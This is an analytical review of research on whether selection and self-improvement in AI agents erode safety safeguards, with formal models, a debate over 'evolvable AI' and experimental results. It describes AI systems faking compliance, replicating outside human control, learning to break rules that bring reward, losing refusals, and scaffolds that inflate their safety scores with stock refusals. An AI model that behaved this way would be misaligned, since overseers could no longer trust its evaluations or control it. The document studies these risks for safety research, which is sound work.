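Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make a similar calculation for AI systems that spend some of their resources on helping people. If helping reduces their fitness by 5%, the ratio of helpful systems to rivals falls to about 7.7% of its starting value in 50 generations. Lo and Zhao call this rapid erosion, but if helpful systems started at 99% of the population, they would still make up 88% after those 50 generations.

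Their generations are also long. Each cycle of training and deployment takes between three months and a year, so 50 generations would take at least 12 years. Promptbreeder went through 20 to 30 generations of prompts in a single run. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations is what matters, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. The formula supports his argument if the safeguard reduces fitness, but if c is zero, selection doesn't remove the safeguard however many generations pass.

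The value of c depends on how the developer turns scores into copies. Suppose agents with the safeguard solve 80% of tasks and agents without it solve 82%. If agents leave copies in proportion to their scores, c is about 0.024 and half the population lacks the safeguard after 186 generations. If instead agents compete in pairs on 100 tasks each, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser, as in Promptbreeder, c is about 0.22 at first and somewhat more later, and half the population lacks the safeguard after about 18 generations. If the developer tested thoroughly enough to eliminate luck and kept only the best agent, the safeguard would disappear after one generation.

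Cadotte shows that selection can also make a population less safe without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose 99% of agents break a rule on 1% of tasks and the rest break it on 10%, so the average violation rate is just under 1.1%. If the careful agents have 5% lower fitness, the average passes 2% after about 49 generations, even though each type still behaves as it did when the developer tested it.

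### Losing a safeguard by accident

A copy of an agent may lack a safeguard that the original had. Let u be the chance of this happening. If the safeguard doesn't affect fitness and every agent starts with it, the share that still has it after t generations is (1 − u)^t. With u = 0.01, half the agents lack it after about 69 generations. If a developer keeps only one agent per generation, the same formula gives the probability that this agent still has the safeguard.

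Copying errors and a fitness cost remove a safeguard faster together than either does alone, because the errors keep producing agents without the safeguard and selection then multiplies them. With a copying error rate of u = 0.01 and a fitness cost of c = 0.05, a population that starts with the safeguard in every agent loses it in half of them after about 32 generations.

Biological mutation rates are a poor guide to the size of u because a language model usually writes the changes to an agent. The model might drop a safety rule to shorten a prompt, or keep the rule because it was instructed to. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that AI systems could evolve faster than organisms because they can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. The same abilities could help preserve a safeguard, since an operator can paste a missing instruction back in.

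If the operator restores the safeguard each generation in a fraction v of the agents that lack it, and selection is neutral, the share without it settles at

u / (u + v)

With u = 0.01 and v = 0.09, the share is 10%. If the operator rewrites the instruction into every agent, the share falls to about 1%, consisting of copies that have just lost the instruction.

### When violations carry a penalty

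Selection can also work in the safeguard's favour. Suppose that for every copy left by an agent with the safeguard, an agent without it leaves only 1 − d. Copying errors still produce agents without it, but these leave fewer descendants. If d is greater than u and nobody restores lost safeguards, the share without it settles at

u / d

With u = 0.01 and d = 0.10, this is 10%. If d is no larger than u, copying errors outpace selection and the safeguard eventually disappears from the population.

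The number of unsafe agents can grow even if their share of the population stays the same. At ten per cent, there are 100 unsafe agents in a population of 1,000 and 100,000 in a population of a million. Cadotte proves a related result for agents that make unauthorised copies of themselves. Even if monitoring removes these copies so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, their number can grow without limit, because an expanding authorised population keeps producing new ones.

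The size of d depends on how often evaluators notice violations and what they do about them. Suppose an agent can take a forbidden shortcut on one task in five, and the shortcut raises its score on that task by 25%. If agents leave copies in proportion to their scores and nobody checks for the shortcut, an agent that uses it scores 5% more overall, so c is just under 0.05. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives zero for a task whenever it catches the shortcut. Catching one use in five cancels the gain. If the evaluator catches half of the uses, an agent that takes the shortcut scores 7.5% less overall, and with u = 0.01 the share of such agents settles at about 13%.

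Checks may also occur in only some generations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which agents leave copies only by finishing the task in 80% of generations and only by following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. All agents in a generation face the same requirement, so a lineage that always pursues the task dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its agents pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, although an agent in this lineage leaves copies only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always pursues the task.

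Occasional checks on the whole population can therefore prevent the complete loss of good conduct without making it reliable. If people never reward the violation, the best strategy is never to commit it. This exact matching of frequencies depends on two extreme assumptions, that all agents face the same test and that those that fail it leave no descendants. With milder penalties, the best mixture of compliance and violation can differ from those frequencies.

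Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from experience how to balance the task and the rule. Later training that rewards only the task can gradually undo this learning. An agent with more experience of people rewarding good conduct takes proportionally longer to lose what it learned, but an agent with limited memory is more vulnerable. Such training doesn't weaken a hard prohibition, but the prohibition can't adapt if the rule turns out to be mistaken. An external safeguard that the agent can't edit has much the same advantage and drawback.

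### When penalties favour looking safe

Raising the penalty seems an obvious way to keep a safeguard. Lo and Zhao show why this can fail when evaluators make mistakes. In their model, humans decide how far AI systems can replicate, and a system judged to be acting for itself loses a fraction π of its offspring. Evaluators misjudge systems with probability ε. There are four inherited types, with these numbers of offspring relative to a system that pays no cost and no penalty:

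- A self-directed system ignores people's interests and has 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- A compliant system really does help people, at a cost c, and has (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- A display system is self-directed but pays c_D to look compliant, and has 1 − c_D.
- An escape system pays c_E to replicate outside human control, and has 1 − c_E.

The table gives these numbers as percentages for the paper's example, in which c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20. At each penalty, the type with the highest percentage spreads.

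| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91.0% | 73.0% | 19.0% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Display | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Escape | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Real compliance spreads only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. When the penalty is lower, systems do better by ignoring people than by helping them. When it is higher, mistaken penalties set compliant systems back so much that systems do better by putting resources into looking good.

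The upper limit on the penalty is

(min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c))

and it rises as evaluators make fewer mistakes. If ε is 0.05 instead of 0.10, the limit is above 1, which is the largest possible penalty, so even the harshest penalty favours real compliance. Better evaluation helps much less if faking is cheap. When looking compliant costs less than being compliant, no penalty in this model makes compliance the most successful type.

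In another part of the model, people reward helpful systems instead of penalising the others. Let s be the chance that a helpful system gets the reward, and 1 − s the chance that a self-directed one gets it by mistake. If B is the reward as a fraction of a system's normal offspring, helping pays for itself when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the reward must be at least 6.25%. This version leaves out systems that fake good behaviour, so it probably understates the accuracy needed.

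Lo and Zhao also simulate what happens after human control ends. In three cases, the average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87% or more for the first 50 generations, but selection eventually favoured shares of 48%, 38% and 20%. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach those levels. Good behaviour soon after a control ends is therefore weak evidence that it will last. Lo and Zhao say that many of the model's parameters are hard to estimate, and present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

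### The dispute over evolvable AI

The main positions in the debate amount to different guesses about these quantities. Hendrycks gives the clearest argument for a positive c. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it can when doing so would help, so he expects agents with weaker constraints to generally outperform those with stronger ones.

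More options help an agent only if it uses them well. A rule against deleting files without asking, for example, prevents some bad actions along with a few good ones. Whether c is positive therefore depends on the tasks, the agent's judgement and who bears the damage. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when the evaluator counts the benefit of a violation and somebody else suffers the harm.

*Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry from April 2026, is about systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. According to its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, the danger depends on who controls reproduction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and decide what reproduces, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Ecosystem scenarios have reliably produced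 cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Boudry answered in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) and in a July PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He argues that current AI is clearly a case of breeding. Müller and colleagues had objected that open-weight models have many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, and that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied preferences make it less likely that every lineage will evolve in the same direction.

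Boudry's reply works for traits on which breeders disagree. It works less well if most breeders want finished tasks and don't check how the agent finished them, because a safeguard that slows agents down would then be a disadvantage almost everywhere. He also argues that an agent bred by malicious users reflects human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, but the agent may lose its safeguard in either case.

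The two sides also disagree about whether greater ability brings a drive for self-preservation or dominance. Boudry argues that such a drive would need deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. This seems a good reason to doubt that it would appear as a by-product of selection on a coding benchmark. But a lineage could lose its safety rules long before it evolved such a drive, because one deletion can remove an instruction, while selection has to build a complex drive through many changes.

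The warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect control selects for evasion is also limited to cases where an operator deletes agents for failing a safety check, much as an antibiotic kills the bacteria that can't evade it. A developer who scores agents only on finished tasks creates no such pressure, so the safeguard's survival depends on how it affects task success and on copying errors.

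Their reply to Boudry makes the stronger point that behavioural tests can miss rare failures. Suppose agents without a safeguard cause a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks but otherwise do as well as the rest. An evaluator that gives each agent 1,000 tasks per generation, and deletes any agent that fails, catches about 9.5% of those without the safeguard. With u = 0.01, about 10.5% of the population ends up without it. With only 100 tasks, the evaluator catches just under 1%, and the safeguard eventually disappears from every agent.

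In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits, without understanding the genetics. That is true, but dog breeders could mostly see the traits they cared about, so the comparison is of little use for a failure too rare to appear in the test.

Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain by deceiving people, since its success at deception doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. This argument fits an ordinary chatbot better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which copies and alters whole agents that score well. People choose the benchmark there, as Boudry says, but an agent's behaviour still affects whether it has descendants.

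He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave badly, so bad behaviour reduces fitness. In the model's terms, he expects d to be large. Müller and colleagues expect usefulness to trade off against controllability, which implies a positive c, and expect people to miss many failures. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents. Their disagreement about today's human-run systems is mostly about the sizes of c, d and u, and neither side gives a number for any of them.

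### What researchers would have to measure

The most direct test of Hendrycks's claim is to run the same agent with and without a safeguard on the tasks used for selection. Detecting a difference as small as 80% versus 82% success would take many trials, about 6,000 independent tasks per agent for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both agents the same tasks could reduce that number. Researchers would then have to apply the developer's rule for choosing parents, because the same two-point gap can produce a very small or a very large c depending on the rule.

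Researchers could measure u by copying and revising agents many times without selecting among them, and counting how often the safeguard disappears. They should test behaviour as well as search the text, since a revision can leave a rule in place but add an exception that makes it useless. They can also measure v by recording how often revisions or the operator restore the safeguard.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers keep lineage records of system prompts, memories, tool libraries, model changes and deployment settings. Researchers could then tell whether many unsafe descendants inherited one early loss of the safeguard or lost it separately. One early loss that spread widely would suggest a fitness advantage or luck, whereas frequent separate losses would suggest a high u.

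The value of d depends on the evaluators. Researchers can plant known violations among ordinary runs and measure how often the evaluators catch them, and how often they wrongly flag harmless runs. The planted violations should include rare and well-hidden ones, or the test will overstate how much pressure evaluators put on unsafe agents. To look for apparent compliance, researchers can run a separate safety test whose results never affect which agents reproduce. If scores on the evaluators' test rise over the generations while scores on the separate test stay flat or fall, selection is probably favouring agents that look safe.

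Researchers can also partly measure whether a system is closer to a breeder or an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh suggest assessing whether agents can create new instances, what those instances inherit, how they vary, what selects among them, and which outside resources they can reach. It would also be useful to measure the share of new agents that start without an operator's approval, since Boudry's position requires that share to stay close to zero.

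Testing Müller and colleagues' claim that selection for intelligence erodes control requires comparing models of increasing ability, for example by measuring c for the same safeguard and kind of task on each. If c rises with ability, or the evaluators catch fewer violations, that would support the claim. If more capable agents find ways to finish their tasks within the rules, c should fall towards zero.

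## Experiments on agents selected only for task performance

Several groups have let agents improve on harmless tasks, with no reward for unsafe behaviour, and then separately tested the agents' safety. These experiments come closest to testing correlated selection. Safety usually got worse, though mostly by far less than in a jailbreak search. In most cases the agent still had its trained refusals and safety instructions, but something it had learned from harmless work outweighed them.

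### Skills chosen for harmless work

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, ran the clearest of these tests. (They are not the group that built EvoSafety.) They studied skills, short texts that tell an agent which tools to call for a kind of task, in what order, and what to do after an error. An agent keeps its skills in a bank, and for each new request a program adds the three most relevant ones to the prompt.

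Each of five models began with a bank of skills drawn from its successful runs on harmless tasks. The bank then evolved over 100 steps. The agent attempted more harmless tasks, and a separate model, GPT-5.4-nano, used the results to propose revisions to the skills. The program accepted a revision only if it raised the average score on a set of harmless test tasks by at least 0.01 and didn't reduce the share of tasks completed in full. Selection therefore acted only on success at harmless tasks. Later versions of the agent inherited the skill bank, while the model's weights, system prompt and tools stayed the same.

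Every ten steps, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents harmful requests from two benchmarks, without letting the results affect which revisions survived. AgentHarm covers misuse of online tools, and SafeAgentBench covers dangerous instructions to a simulated household robot. They measured the unsafe action rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, and the share on which it completed the harmful task.

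Over the 100 steps, success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The unsafe action rate rose by 4.9 points, and the rate of completed harmful tasks rose by 5.4. The average increase in unsafe actions is small, but the rate rose in all ten runs (five models on two benchmarks). If each run had been equally likely to go up or down, all ten would go up about once in 1,000 times.

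Completed harmful tasks rose slightly more than unsafe actions did, so some of the new completions must have come from requests on which the agent had already acted unsafely without finishing the task. On those requests, the skills made the agent more competent at harmful tasks it already attempted.

The starting skills increased unsafe actions more than the evolution did. Adding them to an agent with no skills had raised the unsafe action rate on these two benchmarks by about 10.9 points and the score on harmless tasks by 9.1 points. The 100 steps of evolution that followed brought a similar gain in usefulness but less than half the increase in unsafe actions.

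The experiment also had no control run that accepted revisions regardless of their scores, so the 4.9 points combine the effects of editing and selection. GPT-5.4-nano may write clearer instructions each time it edits a skill, and clearer instructions may help with harmful tasks even without selection.

### Why a useful skill can be dangerous

Other controls do help explain the effect of the skills themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran these with the starting skills, on the same two benchmarks and a third, LPS-Bench, which covers computer tasks such as editing files and changing system settings. Averaged over all five models and three benchmarks, the unsafe action rate was about 43.1% with no skills and 53.4% with the three most relevant ones. It was 43.4% with three skills drawn at random from the same bank, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. On average, then, neither a longer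 prompt nor skills unrelated to the request made the agents less safe.

The step-by-step instructions seem to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the numbered steps from the skills but kept the descriptions, the unsafe action rate of one model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 86.7% to 67.3% on SafeAgentBench and from 30.7% to 16.8% on AgentHarm. Both reduced rates are below those of the same model with no skills. On LPS-Bench the rate fell less, from 66.2% to 58.5%. Giving the agent the raw records of the same harmless tasks, instead of the skills written from them, also produced fewer unsafe actions on all three benchmarks. Turning experience into general instructions makes it reusable, but apparently also makes it easier to apply to a harmful request.

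In one example, the agent is told to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, it points out the danger and refuses. With skills for operating household appliances, it still recognises the danger but microwaves the phone.

When Qwen3-30B received skills, it went from safe to unsafe on 50 of the 316 harmful requests and from unsafe to safe on 11. Some changes would occur anyway because language models vary from run to run, but if the skills had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a rule and then failed to finish the harmful task, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have missed them.

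### Checking each action

Because the skills hadn't removed anything, a safeguard outside the agent could still work. Zhang and colleagues added a checker, a language model that screened each proposed action before the agent carried it out. It received the user's request and up to 20 earlier steps, but not the skills. If it classified an action as unsafe, it ended the run.

For Qwen3-30B with skills, the checker cut the unsafe action rate by 42.7 points on SafeAgentBench, 23.8 on AgentHarm and 46.2 on LPS-Bench. Success on harmless tasks fell by 2.7, 7.1 and 7.7 points, but stayed above that of an agent with neither skills nor checker.

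Most of this reduction has little to do with skills, since the checker also stopped many unsafe actions by agents that had none. Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions by 15.4, 7.9 and 12.4 points without the checker and by 5.3, 0 and 3.1 points with it, so the checker removed most of the added risk. It was still far from sufficient on SafeAgentBench, where the agent with skills acted unsafely on 44% of harmful requests even with the checker.

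These figures are for the starting skills, not those evolved for 100 steps, and they come from a checker that played no part in selection. If a developer selected skills with the checker switched on, each harmless run it wrongly stopped would lower a skill's score. Selection could then favour skills whose actions pass the checker, which would help with harmless tasks but might also let more harmful ones through.

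### Memories that nobody selects

Experience can make an agent less safe even when no versions of it compete. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store lessons from past tasks and retrieve three of them for each new task. This memory carried over to later tasks, while the weights of the seven underlying models stayed fixed. All the lessons came from harmless tasks. The program retrieved lessons by relevance, but it didn't test rival memories against each other and keep the better one.

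All seven models completed more of the 100 harmful browser tasks in the BrowserART benchmark when they had a memory built from 812 web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%, GPT-4o from 37% to 50%, and Qwen3-235B from 39% to 53%. The increases were smaller, about 2 to 7 percentage points, on a larger set of web tests. A second kind of agent, which added to its memory as it worked, showed similar increases.

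Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with a longer version of the system instructions to keep the prompt the same length. Attack success stayed within four points of its original level for every model they tested. GPT-4o wrote the longer instructions and could add constraints, which might have made the agents slightly more careful. But the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' test of unrelated text, which doesn't have that problem.

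Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. Annotators examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On SafeAgentBench, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to the memory having corrected the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent had previously scored as safe because it couldn't produce a valid plan, not because a safeguard had stopped it.

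Most of the increase came early, and attack success then levelled off. In the longest run, which used Qwen3-32B and lasted more than 800 steps, attack success on the web tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. In the simple selection model, by contrast, a rare unsafe variant spreads slowly at first and then takes over. A likely reason for the difference is that the agent reads only three memories at a time, however many it has stored. In a separate test with GPT-4o, retrieving more memories for each task made the agent less safe.

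Zhao and colleagues also gave some agents memories of refusing harmful requests. These memories kept attack success down, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too readily. A developer who kept whichever memory scored best on harmless tasks would therefore tend to discard the refusals.

### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked at four parts of an agent that can change: its underlying model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls it runs).

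The memory test produced the largest fall in refusals. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Its success rate on a set of 50 such bugs rose from 46% to 60%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4% before the test. The weights hadn't changed, so deleting the strategies should bring the refusals back.

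The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This change was smaller than the drop in refusals because a quarter of the requests now got neither a refusal nor an answer that the judge accepted as a success. The agent's measured safety therefore fell by 45 points based on refusals, but by 20 points based on successful attacks.

Shao and colleagues optimised the workflow with AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a model. They ran it for 20 iterations and selected only for accuracy on programming problems, which rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow asked the model for three answers and then chose among them, and nothing in it looked harmful.

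Simple arithmetic can account for much of this. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each try, the tries are independent, and the workflow passes on any answer that isn't a refusal. The chance that all three tries end in refusal is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Repeated answers to one request aren't really independent, so something else probably contributed. Shao and colleagues found, for instance, that the choosing step could prefer a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. But the workflow had in effect acquired a small version of Best-of-N, the attack that succeeds through repeated tries. Selection for correct programs favoured it because asking three times also helps with programming.

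Safeguards were most clearly lost when the model itself changed. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on programming problems the models had written themselves became less safe on every benchmark used, although the researchers saw no harmful content in the training data. In one run, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline under two self-training methods and in three model families. Refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%, within 500 steps. Deleting a memory won't undo this damage, because the trained refusal itself has weakened.

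In the tool tests, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these cases were unsafe. Agents also almost always accepted outside software with malicious code hidden in it. The results show that insecure tools can pass from one task to the next, but not whether the agents had become less careful, because the tests included no comparison with earlier versions of the agents.

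Shao and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points lost, without reducing its success in fixing bugs. A safety instruction at the choosing step of the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level. A prompt helped much more with outside software. Telling the agents to check whether a project was safe raised Qwen3-235B's refusals of malicious projects from 7% to 69%, possibly because the agents had not considered checking before.

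### Experiments that reward the violation

Some other studies of self-improving agents report more dramatic failures, but they are weaker evidence about correlated selection because their set-ups either reward bad behaviour or introduce it directly.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can suddenly abandon their training once they learn from experience that breaking a rule brings more reward. In one of their tests, an agent loses 0.7 units of reward for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy maths problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent does better without the tool on an easy problem it can solve unaided. On a hard problem, it does better on average with the tool if the tool raises its chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

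Each agent carried forward a record of up to five easy problems and then faced hard ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool did so on 57.3% of the hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five rounds, while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The agent overgeneralised from the easy problems, though skipping the tool did earn a higher reward on those. Skipping the tool isn't dangerous in itself, so the experiment tests how well a trained habit lasts and only indirectly tests safety.

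In another test, eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents against colluding. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion still spread over three rounds. When it took six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to nothing. The agents remembered earlier outcomes in both cases, and the payoffs determined what they learned from them.

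In a third test, agents bargained on behalf of an assigned side. An untrained model broke its role more often as the rounds went on, while the version trained to keep to its role stayed consistent for all six rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that the benefits of alignment training erode rapidly, but their results support a narrower claim, that training eroded when experience rewarded the violation and held up in some cases where experience did not reward it.

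In one of their memory experiments, Shao and colleagues wrote records in which a bad practice had earned high ratings, such as a customer-service agent giving refunds that nobody had asked for. Leading models given these records chose the bad practice in 71.8% of test cases on average, and never did so without them. In a live simulation, the service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then changed abruptly after one unjustified refund earned a high rating. The customers' ratings were the score, so the violation raised it directly.

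In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents build skills from 18 tasks, half of them malicious tasks written by an attacker. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved at least one unsafe skill, and 15 caused harm during later, harmless tasks. The agents inherited harmful procedures that an ordinary user could trigger without asking for anything wrong. Checking skills both when an agent saved them and when it retrieved them reduced the share of later tasks with such harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

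In *SEABench* (2026), agents completed 47.2% of tasks after evolving, compared with 35.7% before, but they also had more safety failures. The researchers found these failures with a program that could rewrite each task up to five times in search of a failure. The failures are real, but their number is weak evidence of how often they would occur in normal use.

### Safety training that lasted

The strongest evidence that safeguards do not inevitably erode comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Plaut trained four open-weight models to be safer, then trained them to be more helpful, and measured how much of the added safety remained.

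The tests came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't specify the new dose. The agent should ask for the dose rather than guess. These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes care with ordinary work, whereas the other experiments mostly measured refusals of harmful requests.

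Let S₁ be a model's safety score after safety training alone, S₂ its score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ its score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Plaut defines persistence as

(S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

The metric is the share of the safety training's gain that remained after helpfulness training. The average was 0.84, and the lowest value for any model was 0.64. When the order was reversed, safety training wiped out nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

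This is good evidence that rewarding a model for something other than safety doesn't always destroy its safety. However, Plaut changed model weights by training on a fixed set of examples, rather than copying and altering prompts or skills and keeping the versions that scored best.

That difference matters because safety and helpfulness still traded off. Across all of Plaut's training methods, larger gains in one went with larger losses in the other (R² = 0.77). Even training on both at once produced a compromise. The models that stayed safe also stayed less helpful, so the later training had recovered little of the helpfulness it was meant to improve. A developer who accepts only versions that score higher on helpfulness would continue past that point, and in these models the more helpful versions were usually less safe.

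The trade-off isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures in the same tests. Plaut also says that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case it barely tested whether the safety training would last. It is hard to say why self-training on programming problems weakened refusals while this training mostly preserved caution, because the studies used different methods and defined safety differently. Plaut suggests that careful behaviour may already be close to the best way of being helpful, so later training would change it little.

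### Smaller and slower than a jailbreak search

The table lists the main experiments in which researchers compared agents or models before and after a change. For Han and colleagues, it includes only the tool test.

| Experiment | What is inherited | What is rewarded | Measured change | What happened to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Skills | Success on harmless tasks | Unsafe actions up 4.9 points in 100 steps | Outweighed |
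| Zhao and colleagues | Memories of harmless tasks | Nothing directly | Attack success up about 2 to 14 points | Outweighed |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Coding strategies | Fixing bugs | Refusals down 45 points in three rounds | Outweighed |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Sequence of model calls | Correct programs | Refusals down 31 points in 20 iterations | Still there, but the agent tries three times |
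| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* | Weights | Success in self-training | Refusals down about 25 points in 500 steps | Partly lost |
| Han and colleagues | Record of choices and payoffs | Skipping the tool on easy problems | Tool use down about 12 to 40 points in five rounds | Trained habit outweighed |
| Plaut | Weights | Helpfulness | 16% of the safety gain lost | Mostly kept |

Jailbreak searches produce much larger changes than selection for success on harmless tasks, which raised the unsafe action rate of Zhang and colleagues' agents by only about five points. AutoDAN beat a handwritten prompt on Llama 2 by more than 58 points, and DARWIN-Attack needed fewer than 30 queries per request on average against models from 2026. The closest comparison is with Shamsi and colleagues' experiment, in which ordinary prompt optimisers set to maximise danger raised Qwen3 8B's danger score by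 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers count, since a jailbreak search usually gets many tries at each request, while the agents with evolved skills got one. Zhang and colleagues' agents also started higher, acting unsafely on 43% of harmful requests before they had any skills, which left less room for an increase. The difference in speed is even greater in computing time than in steps, because each step of skill evolution includes a batch of test tasks.

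The smaller effect could still matter more in practice. A jailbreak helps only the people who have it, but an agent carries its skills and memories into every conversation, so a user with a harmful request may not need a special prompt.

None of these experiments tracked whether a written safety rule survived repeated editing. Zhang and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed, and the memory experiments added text without rewriting the agent's instructions. The experiments measured how often new skills and memories outweigh a safeguard that is still there. They do not provide an estimate of u, the selection model's term for how often a rewrite deletes a safeguard.

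## Experiments on agents selected for safety as well as performance

One remedy for the losses in those experiments is to score safety along with task performance, so that agents that behave badly leave fewer descendants. Several groups have tried this, and safety scores usually rose. It is harder to say how much safer the agents became, because selection also favours agents that score higher without behaving better.

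### Keeping designs that no other design beats

With two scores, a search program needs a way to compare a safer agent with a more capable one. It could add the scores together, but then the developer has to decide in advance how much capability a point of safety is worth. Pareto selection avoids that decision. If C is capability and S is safety, design a *dominates* design b when

C(a) ≥ C(b) and S(a) ≥ S(b)

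and at least one of the two is strictly greater. The program keeps every design that no other design dominates.

Suppose three designs score 80, 70 and 65 on capability and 30, 60 and 50 on safety. The program drops the third because the second beats it on both measures. It keeps the first, despite its poor safety, because no other design is as capable. Pareto selection therefore doesn't stop a lineage from trading a safeguard for capability. It does preserve a safer alternative, but somebody still has to choose which design to use.

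*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved *scaffolds* in this way. A scaffold is a program that makes several calls to a language model and combines the results, for example by having copies of the model debate an answer. GPT-4o mini produced the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new scaffolds. The search started from seven hand-written scaffolds. In each generation, AgentBreeder grouped scaffolds with similar code, found the undominated ones in each group, and had Claude alter or combine them to make ten more.

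Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They measured safety with SaladData, a set of harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques, and a language model judged the answers. For the final tests, they used 250 questions per benchmark that they had not used in the search.

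Safety scores rose by an average of 79.4%, or about 32 points, relative to the safest hand-written scaffold, which scored 40.8 out of 100. The table shows the scaffold that Rosser and Foerster selected from each of the three runs as the best combination of safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a question set that the search didn't use but that they considered when choosing these scaffolds. The hand-written scaffolds scored between 85 and 87 on it.

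| Run | Capability, best hand-written scaffold | Capability, selected scaffold | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that capability stayed the same or improved. That is fair for MMLU and GPQA, but in the DROP run the large safety gain came with lower capability, and the selected scaffold did worse than six of the seven hand-written ones. Another scaffold from that run matched or beat all seven hand-written scaffolds on capability, safety and helpfulness, but it was less than six points safer than the safest of them.

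The scaffold with the highest safety score, 95.2, came from the GPQA run and scored only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could inflate their safety scores by giving a stock refusal to any question outside their field. The helpfulness test revealed such scaffolds, and they were excluded from the selection for the table.

Selection may not account for all of the real gains either. In these runs, Claude also received hand-written suggestions for making scaffolds safer, which the other versions of the experiment left out. A run that used the suggestions but selected only for capability would have separated the two effects.

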